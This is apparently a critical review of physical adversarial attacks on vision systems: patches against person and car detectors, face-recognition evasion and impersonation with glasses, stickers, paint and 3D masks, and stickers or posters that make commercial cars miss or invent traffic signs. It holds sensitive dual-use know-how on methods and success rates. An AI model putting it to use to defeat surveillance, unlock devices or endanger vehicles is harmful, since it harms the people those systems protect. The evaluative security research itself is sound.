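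A simulator keeps the sun, camera and pose the same for every pattern, which an outdoor trial cannot do, so any difference in score must come from the pattern. But the texture is never printed, and the image doesn't pass through a real lens and sensor. Lian and colleagues also spread patches designed for the front of the body over the whole body, because patches on the front alone did badly when seen from all sides. This gives the pattern more area, but its designers didn't optimise it for that arrangement.

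### Cardboard figures and real people

Bagley and colleagues tested patches in a laboratory with some of the control that a simulator offers. They used a screen to show every patch in exactly the same position in front of each of six cardboard figures, which removes differences in printing and pose. In digital tests on YOLOv2, their two block-coloured patches lowered AP to 22.2 and 16.3, while the patch of Thys and colleagues lowered it to 25.0.

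The new patches also outperformed the older one in front of the camera at most distances and angles. Bagley and colleagues expected every patch to work best when it faced the camera and to weaken steadily as the angle increased to either side. The results only roughly matched this expectation, and some patches still worked at extreme angles. The new patches' advantage may partly reflect selection, because Bagley and colleagues generated patches with up to 36 different numbers of blocks, along with other variations, and selected two of them, while a single patch represented the older method.

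They then filmed real people who held the patches while turning, stretching and moving around the frame. Both the new and the old patch had only partial success, and the detector still found the person in most of the shifted and rotated positions. The frames for the two patches did not match exactly, so they cannot show which patch was better, but they suggest that results with a motionless cut-out overstate how well a patch would hide someone who is walking around.

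### Cars seen from above

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compare digital and physical results for two ways of hiding a car from an overhead camera. One is a printed sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres laid on the roof. The other is a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, laid on the ground around the car. The detector was YOLOv3, retrained on overhead images, and the attacker knew its internals.

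The digital tests included random patches of the same size in the same positions. The figures below are AP for cars and the average percentage by which the patches lowered each car's objectness score.

| Patch | AP | Fall in objectness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2 | – |
| Random, on the roof | 20.0 | 29% |
| Optimised, on the roof | 6.0 | 73% |
| Random, around the car | 27.3 | 21% |
| Optimised, around the car | 7.5 | 86% |

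Woo and Lee conclude that the optimised patterns caused most of the drop in detection performance, rather than the mere presence of a patch. The objectness scores support this, but the AP figures do not, since a random sheet on the roof accounts for 72% of the fall in AP and random strips for 59%. The two measures also give conflicting results on whether simulating fog, rain and snow during optimisation helps. Woo and Lee say it does not, because patches made this way lowered objectness scores less in every comparison. Yet the same patches produced a lower AP, and so a stronger attack, in all three arrangements they tested digitally.

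The physical trial used footage of three cars (grey, white and blue) in sun and shade. A camera at the height of a ten-storey building recorded 5,225 frames of a side street, and a drone 60 metres up recorded 2,126 frames of a car park. In the street, the roof sheet reduced the average objectness score by 66% to 80%, to between 0.197 and 0.343 of its value without the patch. The strips, which had been the stronger attack in digital tests, reduced it by only 57% and 25%, to 0.429 and 0.748 of that value.

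Woo and Lee's explanation is that the roof sheet moves with the car and stays in view. The strips work by changing the car's surroundings, so a small error in placement or a change of viewpoint disrupts them. The explanation is plausible, but the physical trial did not include a random sheet or random strips as controls, so it cannot show how much of either effect came from optimisation. Woo and Lee also credit the physical results to a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues. If the measurements date from then, the printed patches may not be the ones used in the digital tests.

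A patch can lower a car's score without hiding the car from the detector. If a car scored 0.95 on average without a patch, a ratio of 0.343 would leave it at 0.33, still above a threshold of 0.25.

The evidence on smoothness penalties is uncertain, but they helped in the digital tests. The strips lowered objectness scores by 33% without a penalty, 81% with a moderate one and 47% with a very strong one. Bagley and colleagues had found almost no benefit. Wu and colleagues suggest why the penalty can help even on a computer. When software shrinks a detailed patch to fit the picture, some of its pixels hardly affect the result, so the search has little information about how to change them. The penalty makes these pixels closer in colour to their neighbours. In the patches made by Bagley and colleagues, all the pixels in a block already share a colour, which may be why the penalty added so little.

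### Patches for driving scenes

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, focus on transfer between detectors. They optimised a single patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, adjusting each model's weight during the search. They also blanked out random parts of the patch so that its effect would not depend on one small area. The table gives AP on a standard image collection, averaged over all object classes, with a patch pasted at the centre of each object.

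| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 60.1 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| Plain white | 53.8 | 45.6 | 52.1 |
| Method of Thys and colleagues, on YOLOv5 | 25.2 | 33.6 | 37.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 |

SSD is the only detector in the table on which neither patch was optimised. Zhu and colleagues tested transfer more widely by changing the pair of models used for optimisation. With Faster R-CNN and SSD, AP on the unseen YOLOv5 was 28.2. With YOLOv5 and SSD, AP on the unseen Faster R-CNN was 33.9. Both figures are less than five points above those for the chosen pair and far below those for plain white, so the patches transferred among these three detectors in digital tests.

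The older method performs nearly as well, so much of this transfer does not depend on the new one. On a second image collection, the older method was slightly stronger against YOLOv5. The adjustable weights also contributed very little, since removing them raised AP by less than half a point on each detector.

There is much less evidence of how well the attack works outside the stored images. Zhu and colleagues placed patches on the sides and backs of trucks in the CARLA simulator and printed others for indoor and outdoor scenes. Their pictures of successful attacks from these tests show that the attack can work after printing. They describe the success rates as high, but don't report the rates or the number of attempts.

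### Digital and printed results compared

The table compares digital and physical results from three of these studies, which used the same or a similar measure for both. The aerial trial's score ratios have been converted to percentage falls.

| Attack | Measure | Digital | Printed and filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt, Xu and colleagues | ASR | 74% | 57% |
| Clothes, *3D Invisible Cloak* | ASR | 87% | up to 100% standing, 77% moving |
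| Roof sheet, Woo and Lee | fall in score | 73% | 66–80% in the street, 25–79% in the car park |
| Strips around the car, Woo and Lee | fall in score | 86% | 25–57% |

The gap between digital and physical results varies from attack to attack. The T-shirt lost about a quarter of its success rate when it was printed and filmed, and the strips lost at least a third of their effect, while the roof sheet lost little or nothing in the street. The clothes did better on a person standing still than in digital tests, perhaps because a motionless wearer is an easier case than a varied set of images. The loss seems to depend mainly on how far the pattern departs from the position and shape its designers simulated. The attack that does better in digital tests can therefore do worse in physical ones, as happened with the strips and the roof sheet.

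### Tracking and thermal cameras

Surveillance software often includes a tracker, which links the detections of a person from one frame to the next and assigns an identity to each path. If the detector misses somebody for a few frames, the tracker can often predict where they should be and resume the path when the detector finds them again. Dela Cruz and colleagues, in their 2026 review of attacks on surveillance, argue that because of this, a pattern that hides a person in one frame may have little practical effect.

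Some attacks on trackers make the tracker lose its target gradually, and others make it swap the identities of two people or follow a path that belongs to nobody. Most early attacks altered image files, but in 2024 Long and colleagues extended the idea to printed patches with a method called PapMOT. According to Woo and Lee's summary, PapMOT disrupts both detection and the linking of detections between frames.

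Thermal cameras record heat, so a printed colour pattern may not appear in the image at all. Dela Cruz and colleagues list attacks that instead use heated bulbs, infrared blocks and stickers, and special clothing. Other attacks target a visible-light and a thermal camera together, which is harder because the same object needs a pattern that works on both. Some recent clothing contains heating elements that the wearer can switch on, so it looks harmless until then and may pass an earlier inspection.

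The review summarises the literature rather than measuring attacks itself, so it is good evidence that such attacks are feasible but weak evidence about how often they would succeed. Its main criticism also applies to the trials on people and cars. A result from a visible-light camera may overstate the risk to a system that also has a thermal camera, or understate it if the attacker has prepared for both.

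### What the trials establish

The trials show that an optimised pattern can have a much greater effect than the material that carries it, even in front of a real camera. The strongest physical evidence comes from the comparison between two optimised T-shirts and from the tests with noise on a screen. In both cases the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. Almost all the evidence that patterns transfer to other models comes from digital tests, and Xu and colleagues observe that transfer is considerably weaker in the physical world.

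The number of frames in a trial can overstate how much evidence it provides, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The aerial footage ran at 25 frames a second, so its 7,351 frames are just under five minutes of video of three cars. In the car park, the score ratio for the roof sheet ranged from 0.208 to 0.746 depending on the car and the light, so a trial with three other cars could have given quite a different average.

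Most of the physical trials also used old detectors. YOLOv3 dates from 2018, and YOLOv2 is older. Bagley and colleagues chose YOLOv2 to compare their results with earlier work, and Woo and Lee wanted a detector with an explicit objectness score. But the simulations suggest that detectors differ greatly in their resistance, and that many attacks work poorly against the more recent ones. A success against YOLOv2 therefore does not show that the same garment would hide its wearer from YOLO26.

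Perhaps the largest gap between these trials and a working system is that the trials score single frames. With an attack success rate of 57%, the T-shirt still fails in 43% of frames, so at 25 frames a second the detector would report the wearer about 11 times a second on average. The success rate does not measure how those detections are spread over time. If they were evenly spaced, a tracker could probably follow the wearer without interruption, but if they came in bunches, the wearer might go unseen for several seconds at a time, long enough to pass through a doorway.

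## Trials with people against face recognition

Some people are much harder than others to disguise with a pattern meant to defeat face recognition, so the number of people in a trial matters more than the number of photographs. Most of the trials below had between three and twenty participants and took place in a laboratory. In their 2024 survey, Wang and colleagues cite 26 papers with photographs of people taken under controlled conditions and only four with tests of complete systems such as phones.

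### Glasses and hats

The 2016 trial of printed glasses had three participants, all members of the research team. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned frames on glossy paper for about 22 US cents each and attached them to real glasses. The wearers stood indoors at a fixed distance from the camera and kept a neutral expression. The attack was white-box and targeted two networks, one that could recognise 10 people and one that could recognise 143. Each network gave every person on its list a probability and output the most likely one, so a wearer dodged recognition when the network output somebody else. Neither network compared embeddings with a threshold.

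| Wearer | People on the network's list | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | 88% | 48% |
| B | 10 | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| C | 10 | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| A | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 143 | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| C | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column counts only photographs in which the target's probability also exceeded a threshold. Impersonation either worked well or hardly at all, depending on the wearer and the randomly chosen target.

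Wearer C reached the 80% only with larger frames. With the standard frames, the smaller network recognised him in every photograph. He was the only one of the ten people the network was trained to recognise who wore glasses in the training photographs, and Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him.

The trial had no plain glasses as a control. In a follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), the same team digitally added realistic but unoptimised frames to photographs. Against two similar networks, these frames caused dodging in 7.81% of cases (10 people) and 26.87% (143 people). The researchers guessed that some people wore no glasses in any of their training photographs. After they retrained both networks with glasses added, unoptimised frames caused dodging in at most 4.60% of cases. Ordinary glasses may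 therefore explain part of the success in 2016, but they cannot explain most of it.

In 2019, *AdvHat* tested a printed sticker on a hat against ArcFace, then the best public face recognition model, with ten people aged 5 to 36. ArcFace compares embeddings of faces. The baseline was a photograph of the person in the same hat without the sticker, so the results exclude the effect of the hat but not the effect of covering part of it with paper. The sticker lowered the similarity to the wearer's own photograph by more than 0.5 for eight people. The other two were children under ten, whose similarity was lower to begin with.

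Only one of the ten wearers still had a similarity above 0.2. According to *AdvHat*, thresholds for ArcFace range from 0.328 to 0.823 depending on how many false matches the operator accepts, so at least nine of the ten would not have been recognised at any threshold in that range. The researchers photographed four of the wearers again with their heads tilted or turned and in different lighting. The sticker still worked, but less well when the wearer's head was raised and less of the sticker was visible.

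### Why dodging is easier than impersonation

Impersonation is harder than evading recognition because the pattern has to move the face embedding close to one particular stored embedding, and in 512 dimensions very few directions are close to any given one. If two embeddings pointed in independent random directions, their cosine similarity would average 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. A match threshold of 0.35 would be about eight standard deviations above that average.

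Real embeddings are not random, but the calculation suggests why a pattern that merely disturbs recognition almost never makes its wearer look like a chosen person. The unoptimised glasses, for example, dodged the larger network in more than a quarter of cases but impersonated a randomly chosen target in fewer than one in 10,000.

Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, tested dodging and impersonation on the same ten people. They computed stickers with full knowledge of ArcFace, printed them at 13 by 5.8 centimetres and put them on the participants' foreheads. In the dodging trials, where the stickers did not have to make the wearer resemble anyone in particular, the average similarity to the wearer's own photograph fell by about 0.6, from 0.92 to 0.31. In the impersonation trials, the average similarity to the target rose by only about 0.2,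 from 0.09 to 0.30.

Zheng and colleagues report similarities instead of success rates, so readers can compare their figures with any threshold. The table applies three thresholds to the average similarity in each of the ten dodging and ten impersonation trials.

| Match threshold | Dodging succeeds | Impersonation succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.40 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
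| 0.50 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Dodging and impersonation are equally hard at a threshold of 0.30. The lowest threshold in *AdvHat*, 0.328, corresponds to a false acceptance rate of one in ten, which would be far too high for a phone or a locked door. Operators would use higher thresholds, where dodging is much easier than impersonation.

### Masks that copy the victim

The best results for impersonation come from masks that imitate the shape of the victim's face as well as its colours. Yang, Liu and colleagues (*Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, 2023) 3D-printed coloured masks that cover part of the face and pasted them onto volunteers. Their method, AT3D, reconstructs the victim's face from a photograph and describes it with 224 numbers for shape, expression and texture. It then adjusts these numbers so that a known recognition model identifies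 the wearer as the victim. Because every version it tries is a plausible face, the result is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of that one model.

In digital tests on 400 pairs of faces, pieces covering the eyes and nose fooled a commercial recognition service in 87% to 89% of cases. Flat patterns over the same area, optimised for varied viewing conditions, fooled it in 36% to 43%.

The physical trial used 50 attacker-victim pairs. On three commercial recognition services, the average similarity score between attacker and victim rose from 8–24 out of 100 to 75–84. Four commercial services that check for signs of a false face accepted the attacker in 41 to 48 of the 50 cases. Yang and colleagues also tested two phones and two access control systems, which they did not name, that combined face recognition with such checks. One device accepted the attacker in 23 of 50 cases, and the other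 three accepted the attacker in 6, 7 and 3 of 10 cases.

These are strong results for a black-box attack on finished products, although they describe devices as they were in 2023. They don't show how much of the success came from optimisation, because Yang and colleagues compared the masks with the attackers' bare faces and not with a plain 3D print of the victim's eyes and nose, which might also have fooled some of the devices. Resemblance clearly helps, since starting the search from the victim's features instead of random noise raised the success rate on a commercial service from 45% to 85% in the digital tests.

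### The same paint on ten models

In March 2026, Borsukiewicz and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg published a face-paint study that tested the same photographs on ten models, which makes it the best evidence of how much a result depends on the model. They took 1,120 photographs of 20 people in five poses and at two distances. They photographed each person with a bare face, a random pattern and two optimised patterns, one of chevrons and the other of stripes in a restricted set of colours. Each pattern took five to ten minutes to paint. Everybody wore the same patterns, which the researchers had computed without using the participants' faces.

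The table shows how accurately each model recognised photographs of the same person. The last column gives the results when an image generator added the chevrons to existing photographs.

| Model | Type | Bare face | Random | Chevrons | Stripes | Chevrons, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (VGGFace2) | convolutional | 0.995 | 0.908 | 0.487 | 0.623 | 0.162 |
| FaceNet (CASIA) | convolutional | 0.986 | 0.900 | 0.553 | 0.621 | 0.035 |
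| SFace | convolutional | 0.989 | 0.902 | 0.680 | 0.677 | 0.041 |
| IDiff-Face | convolutional | 0.986 | 0.907 | 0.787 | 0.776 | 0.365 |
| IResNet50 | convolutional | 0.994 | 0.957 | 0.801 | 0.829 | 0.310 |
| TransFace | transformer | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.907 | 0.912 | 0.497 |
| SwinFace | transformer | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.941 | 0.968 | 0.487 |
| EdgeFace | transformer | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.944 | 0.949 | 0.442 |
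| IResNet100 | convolutional | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.950 | 0.955 | 0.117 |
| IResNet18 | convolutional | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.972 | 0.967 | 0.168 |

The chevrons made one FaceNet model fail on about half of the photographs, but four of the ten models still recognised at least 94% of them. Accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points on the three transformers, a newer type of network. The random pattern alone produced between a fifth and a third of that fall.

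Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that transformers are significantly more robust than convolutional networks. The results on real faces only partly support this, because the two least affected models, IResNet18 and IResNet100, are convolutional. Training data may matter as much as architecture. SFace and IDiff-Face, which were trained on synthetic faces, were among the four most affected models. The transformer TransFace and the three IResNet models were trained on the same collection of real faces, and TransFace was the third least affected of these four.

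Knowing the model also helped the attacker less than one might expect. The researchers computed the chevrons on TransFace, which still recognised 91% of the painted faces. Both FaceNets, which they had not used to compute the pattern, recognised far fewer.

The simulation overstated the chevrons' effect on every model, but by very different amounts. SwinFace's accuracy was 0.487 in simulation and 0.941 on real faces, while IResNet100's was 0.117 and 0.950. Borsukiewicz and colleagues say that their simulation generally preserves the order of the models. It ranked the transformers above both FaceNets, as the trials on real faces did, but it placed IResNet100 among the three most vulnerable models, when only one model resisted the chevrons better than IResNet100 on real faces.

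The researchers chose the match thresholds using the bare-face photographs from the same sessions. A system with a stricter threshold could have failed more often. Several participants said they couldn't unlock their phones with Face ID while wearing an optimised pattern, and the researchers suggest that a strict threshold was the reason. The researchers do not say how many people tried, or whether the random pattern had the same effect.

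A trial with a forehead patch also found FaceNet easier to fool than a stronger model. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) built a grey, symmetrical pattern called GaP from random blobs. At each step, they kept the blob that most lowered ArcFace's similarity score, which took a total of about 10,000 queries. Ten people wore the same printed patch and walked towards a camera, turning their heads by up to 15 degrees. The researchers filmed each person for 60 seconds indoors and outdoors.

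ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 63% to 72% of frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%, even though the search had never used FaceNet. The models compared each frame with ten photographs of the wearer and a database of strangers, and the attack counted as successful when a stranger was the closer match. This measure has no match threshold and tends to rise with the size of the database, because each additional stranger could be a closer match. Both models did worse with a database of about 200,000 photographs than with one of about 13,000.

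Kaznacheev and colleagues report no results for the same people filmed without the patch. They did test digital controls, pasting either an unoptimised rectangle or a piece of another person's forehead onto photographs.

| Forehead covering | Success against ArcFace | Success against FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% |
| GaP | 80.7% | 86.4% |

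Optimisation accounts for nearly all of the effect against ArcFace, but a strip of somebody else's skin accounts for most of it against FaceNet. The very high misidentification rates on video are therefore due more to FaceNet's fragility than to the patch.

### A commercial camera and five volunteers

In March 2026, Leonenkova and colleagues published a trial against a commercial face recognition camera whose internals they did not know. Their attack, DiPA, displays an adversarial pattern on a phone that the user holds near their mouth. It needs no printing, but it requires a portrait of the user and ten minutes to an hour of computation. For each method, five volunteers tried five patches each, and tried each patch five times, for a total of 125 trials. The success counts below are calculated from the published rates.

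| Pattern on the phone | ASR | Successes in 125 trials | Confidence that a face is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling-Attack | 0.24 | 30 | 43.9 |
| FaceOff | 0.24 | 30 | 52.0 |
| AdvMask | 0.28 | 35 | 56.3 |
| DiPA | 0.48 | 60 | 62.6 |
| DiPA with smoothness penalty | 0.56 | 70 | 61.6 |

This is good evidence that the attack can work on a finished product, but weak evidence of how often it would work on other people, because repeated trials on one face are not independent. An average of 0.56 could mean that the attack succeeded about half the time for all five volunteers, or that it nearly always succeeded for three and hardly ever for the other two. The published averages do not show which of these happened.

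Even if an attack worked on all five volunteers, it might fail on many other people. If it worked on only 55% of the population, it would still work on all five randomly chosen volunteers about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The comparison between methods is somewhat more reliable, since the same five people tried all of them. However, AdvMask was designed for fabric face masks, so testing it on a phone screen may put it at a disadvantage.

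A phone in front of the mouth also hides part of the face, whatever it displays. Leonenkova and colleagues note that the camera still "correctly detected" the person when the phone showed a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern. They give no numbers for these controls, and "correctly detected" could mean that the camera recognised the person or only that it found a face.

The older attacks covered the same part of the face and succeeded in at most 28% of trials, so hiding the mouth probably explains no more than half of DiPA's best result. DiPA's advantage was slight on Face++, a commercial online service. The similarity between photographs with and without the patch was 0.755 for its better variant and 0.784 for the best of the older attacks.

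### Missing a face and failing to recognise it

If the system never finds a face, it has nothing to compare, so a success rate that counts every unrecognised person as a dodging success can combine failures to detect a face with failures to recognise it. Sharif and colleagues treat evading the face detector as a separate attack with its own method. They also describe earlier attempts to evade detection, including make-up and hairstyles that an artist designed by observing how a widely used detector worked, and glasses with infrared lights that added noise to the camera image.

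The difference between failing to detect a face and failing to identify it matters most for surveillance. If the system detects a face but cannot identify it, there may still be an image that an operator can inspect or search again with a better model, whereas a missed face may leave no such record. At a locked door, either failure usually means the door stays shut.

The confidence scores in the phone trial help to distinguish disrupted recognition from disrupted detection. The camera was more confident that a face was present with DiPA than with any of the older attacks, which suggests that DiPA mainly disrupted recognition. Some of the older attacks' few successes may have come from interfering with detection. Leonenkova and colleagues don't give the camera's confidence without a phone in view, so it is unclear how much DiPA disturbed detection.

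### Whether a guard would notice

Sharif and colleagues chose glasses because people commonly wear them, so a wearer could plausibly deny trying to deceive. For the follow-up study, they trained a generator on 16,680 images made from real frame designs to make the patterns look more ordinary. Researchers mostly dropped this aim in later trials. Zheng and colleagues left it to future work, arguing that attacks on real faces were hard enough without it. Kaznacheev and colleagues concede that people would probably notice their forehead patch.

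According to the survey *Face De-Identification*, researchers mostly argue that their attacks are inconspicuous rather than measuring it, even when the attacks are designed to look natural. None of the trials with face paint, GaP or DiPA tested whether a guard would notice anything. Chevrons across the face would be hard to miss. A phone is much more ordinary, but people don't normally hold one against the mouth with a bright pattern facing the camera. Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that in most situations, covering the face would be simpler and give stronger anonymity.

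Impersonation is therefore most worrying where nobody is watching, such as at an unattended door or on a stolen phone, and the 3D-printed masks succeeded against systems of this kind. Dodging is of little use there because a person the system doesn't recognise stays locked out. It is useful mainly against surveillance cameras, which often film people from farther away and at less convenient angles than the cameras in these trials.

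## Tests on commercial vehicles

Many new cars have a camera behind the windscreen that reads traffic signs and shows them on the dashboard. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States offer this. Manufacturers don't publish their models, so an attacker has to use a transfer attack. Tests on real cars therefore provide evidence about physical transfer, which is mostly missing from the trials on people and vehicles because they measured transfer almost entirely on stored images.

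### A car on a test track in 2019

Morgulis and three colleagues at Harman, a supplier of car electronics, altered speed-limit signs so that a car would read a different speed. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), they describe this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system. They used only shades of grey, so that a driver might mistake the changes for wear or sun damage.

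The researchers expected fewer than 5% of their altered signs to work on the car, so they screened them before printing any. They showed about 1,500 signs on a television screen, photographed them from several angles, and kept about 100 that a second recognition model misread in more than 90% of views. They chose a smaller set of these by hand, printed them at full size, and placed them around a test track together with unaltered signs. They then drove the car around the track for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the output of its sign reader.

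The car read the true speed, read the false speed the attackers had chosen, ignored the sign, or stopped reading signs for about a minute. Morgulis and colleagues counted the false speed and the stoppage as successes. By that measure, about 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs did so in almost every lap. They counted an ignored sign as a failure, although that is what a hiding attack aims for. The printed signs had already passed a strict selection, so the 40% is weak evidence of how often an unselected pattern would transfer.

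### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang, Xie and their co-authors at the University of California, Irvine, presented a much broader test in February 2025 at NDSS, a security conference. They borrowed or rented four car models from leading US brands, from model years 2023 or 2024, and tested them on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They used printed stickers meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign from the cars.

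Wang and colleagues chose the three hiding attacks that had been reported to work on models other than the one used to compute them: RP₂ (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None had public code, so they rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. In the original test conditions, the rebuilt RP₂ and FTE came within about three percentage points of their published success rates, and SIB did considerably better than published. Flaws in the rebuilt attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the later results.

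One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, giving five pairs of car and sign type. The researchers tested three attacks on each pair, computing each attack once on YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN, which gave 30 combinations. They drove past each sign three times. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run.

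| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Successful combinations on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The attack with by far the best published transfer rate never worked. Its inventors had reported fooling a commercial car with it, but that test was a single attempt on one unidentified model.

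The two successful attacks were against the stop-sign function of the same car, and each hid the sign in all three runs. The same two methods failed on that car every time when computed on the other detector, so putting a sticker on the sign was not enough by itself. No attack hid the speed limit from any car tested.

Three runs are very few, and an attack that worked 60% of the time would succeed all three times in about one case in five (0.6³ ≈ 0.22). But none of the 30 combinations gave a mixed result, which suggests that the outcome for a given car and sticker hardly varies under the same conditions. The schedule also already took over two hours per car, and the light would have changed during additional runs.

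Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is generous because they counted all the sales of five brands, one of which they did not test, and assumed that every model of a brand behaves like the one they drove.

### What the car remembers

A design that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation may explain part of the gap between the published rates and the cars' behaviour. Once the car has detected a sign, it keeps the detection until it has passed the sign's position, however long that takes. To test for this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where the sign had stood. Three of the four cars still retained the detection after 60 seconds in every trial. An ordinary tracker typically keeps an object for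 at most three seconds after last detecting it.

The design makes sense for the driver, since a stop sign matters until the car reaches it and a new speed limit applies only from the sign onwards. It also changes what an attack has to achieve. Suppose a car gets ten chances to read a sign as it approaches, and that the outcomes are independent. A hiding attack must work every time, because a single correct reading goes into memory. If it works 90% of the time at each moment, it succeeds overall with probability

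0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

An appearing attack needs only one false reading. If it works just 10% of the time at each moment, its overall probability of success is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The second attack looks far weaker in any single frame but is nearly twice as likely to succeed on the car.

Assuming independence exaggerates the effect, because an attack that works in one frame will often work in the next, nearly identical one. If all ten moments had the same outcome, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the appearing attack 10%, just as in a single frame. Real cars presumably fall between full independence and identical outcomes.

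Memorisation cannot fully explain why the hiding attacks failed, either. The one car that did not memorise signs resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car that two attacks fooled did memorise them. The low test speed may also have made the attacks less effective. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph, and at that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres. At 25 mph it takes less than five seconds, so the sign reader has far fewer chances to recognise the sign.

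### Earlier attacks, scored again

Few researchers can obtain a fleet of cars, so Wang and colleagues devised two measures that estimate the effect of memorisation from tests on open models. They divide the approach to the sign into n distance bands and measure the share of frames, fᵢ, in which the attack works in band i. The number of chances to memorise the sign is m = d / (v · t), where d is the distance from which the model can detect an unaltered sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the shortest time in which the car can read and store a sign. Then

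SysHA = Π fᵢ^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n)

where Π multiplies over all the bands. SysHA is the estimated success rate of a hiding attack and SysAA that of an appearing attack.

On the model it was designed for, RP₂ hid the sign in 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100% of frames in six five-metre bands, from nearest to farthest, an average of 56.8%. But if a car travels at 10 metres a second and needs half a second to store a sign, it gets one chance to store it in each band. SysHA is then the product of the six rates, or 0.65%, mainly because the car nearly always reads the sign between 5 and 10 metres away.

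If the car needs a full second, it gets only three chances and SysHA rises to about 8%. The true value of t is unknown, since the experiment showed only that one second is enough. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The table gives their results for hiding a stop sign, first on the model each attack was designed for and then averaged over six other models.

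| Attack | Original model, frames | Original model, SysHA | Other models, frames | Other models, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The average SysHA on the other models is 12.6%, which Wang and colleagues point out is much closer to the result on the cars than the published rates were. This agreement is weak support for their explanation, because two successes in 30 are compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 22%, and the cars were moving much more slowly than the formula assumes.

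Re-scoring raises the success rates of appearing attacks instead of lowering them. SIB also has a version that makes a detector report a stop sign that isn't there. On the original model, this version succeeded in about a third as many frames as the hiding version. With memorisation, its estimated success rate is 87.6% on the original model and 64.2% on the others, well above the hiding version in both cases. Some refinements also add less after re-scoring. One design for making a fake sign work at more distances added about 22 percentage points to the per-frame success rate, but less than two to SysAA, which was already 98.2%.

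### A fake sign on two production cars

Ningfei Wang, the study's lead author, said in UC Irvine's statement on the study (2025) that memorisation makes spoofing a fake stop sign "much easier than we expected". The tests on the four cars included only hiding attacks, so this conclusion rested on the formula and on open models.

A test on production cars followed in November 2025. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes posters, designed with an image generator, that look like graffiti or logos but are detected as traffic signs. Ma, Wang and colleagues drove two cars from leading brands past the posters ten times in each scenario while an observer in the back seat watched the display. They moved the car away between runs to clear its memory. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing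 sign in 97% of runs.

The theory of memorisation predicts this result for an appearing attack, but the result isn't a clean test of the theory. The 5 km/h poster had already fooled YOLOv5, the detector used to compute it, in 97.7% of frames on a sunny day, so memorisation could have added little. Ma and colleagues also describe no runs past ordinary graffiti of the same size and style, which would have shown how readily these cars report signs that do not exist. Even so, their result and the 28 failures out of 30 for hiding attacks suggest that false signs are a more immediate risk to such cars than hidden ones.

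### From a missed sign to a missed stop

All these tests measured success by what the car displayed or recorded. In a self-driving car, a misread sign matters only if it changes how the car moves. Five of the six researchers who ran the four-car test had studied this effect earlier in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), using a simulated car with a tracker, a route planner and controls for steering and braking. They filmed printed stop signs outdoors, measured how often detectors missed them at each distance, and made the simulated car miss signs at the same rates.

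The most effective attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames, yet the car never ran a stop sign in ten trials at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. This is because of the distances at which the detector missed the sign. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop. One of the attacks worked mostly at longer range, and between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames. The tracker had therefore picked up the sign before the car had to brake. When Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the distances that matter for braking, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points.

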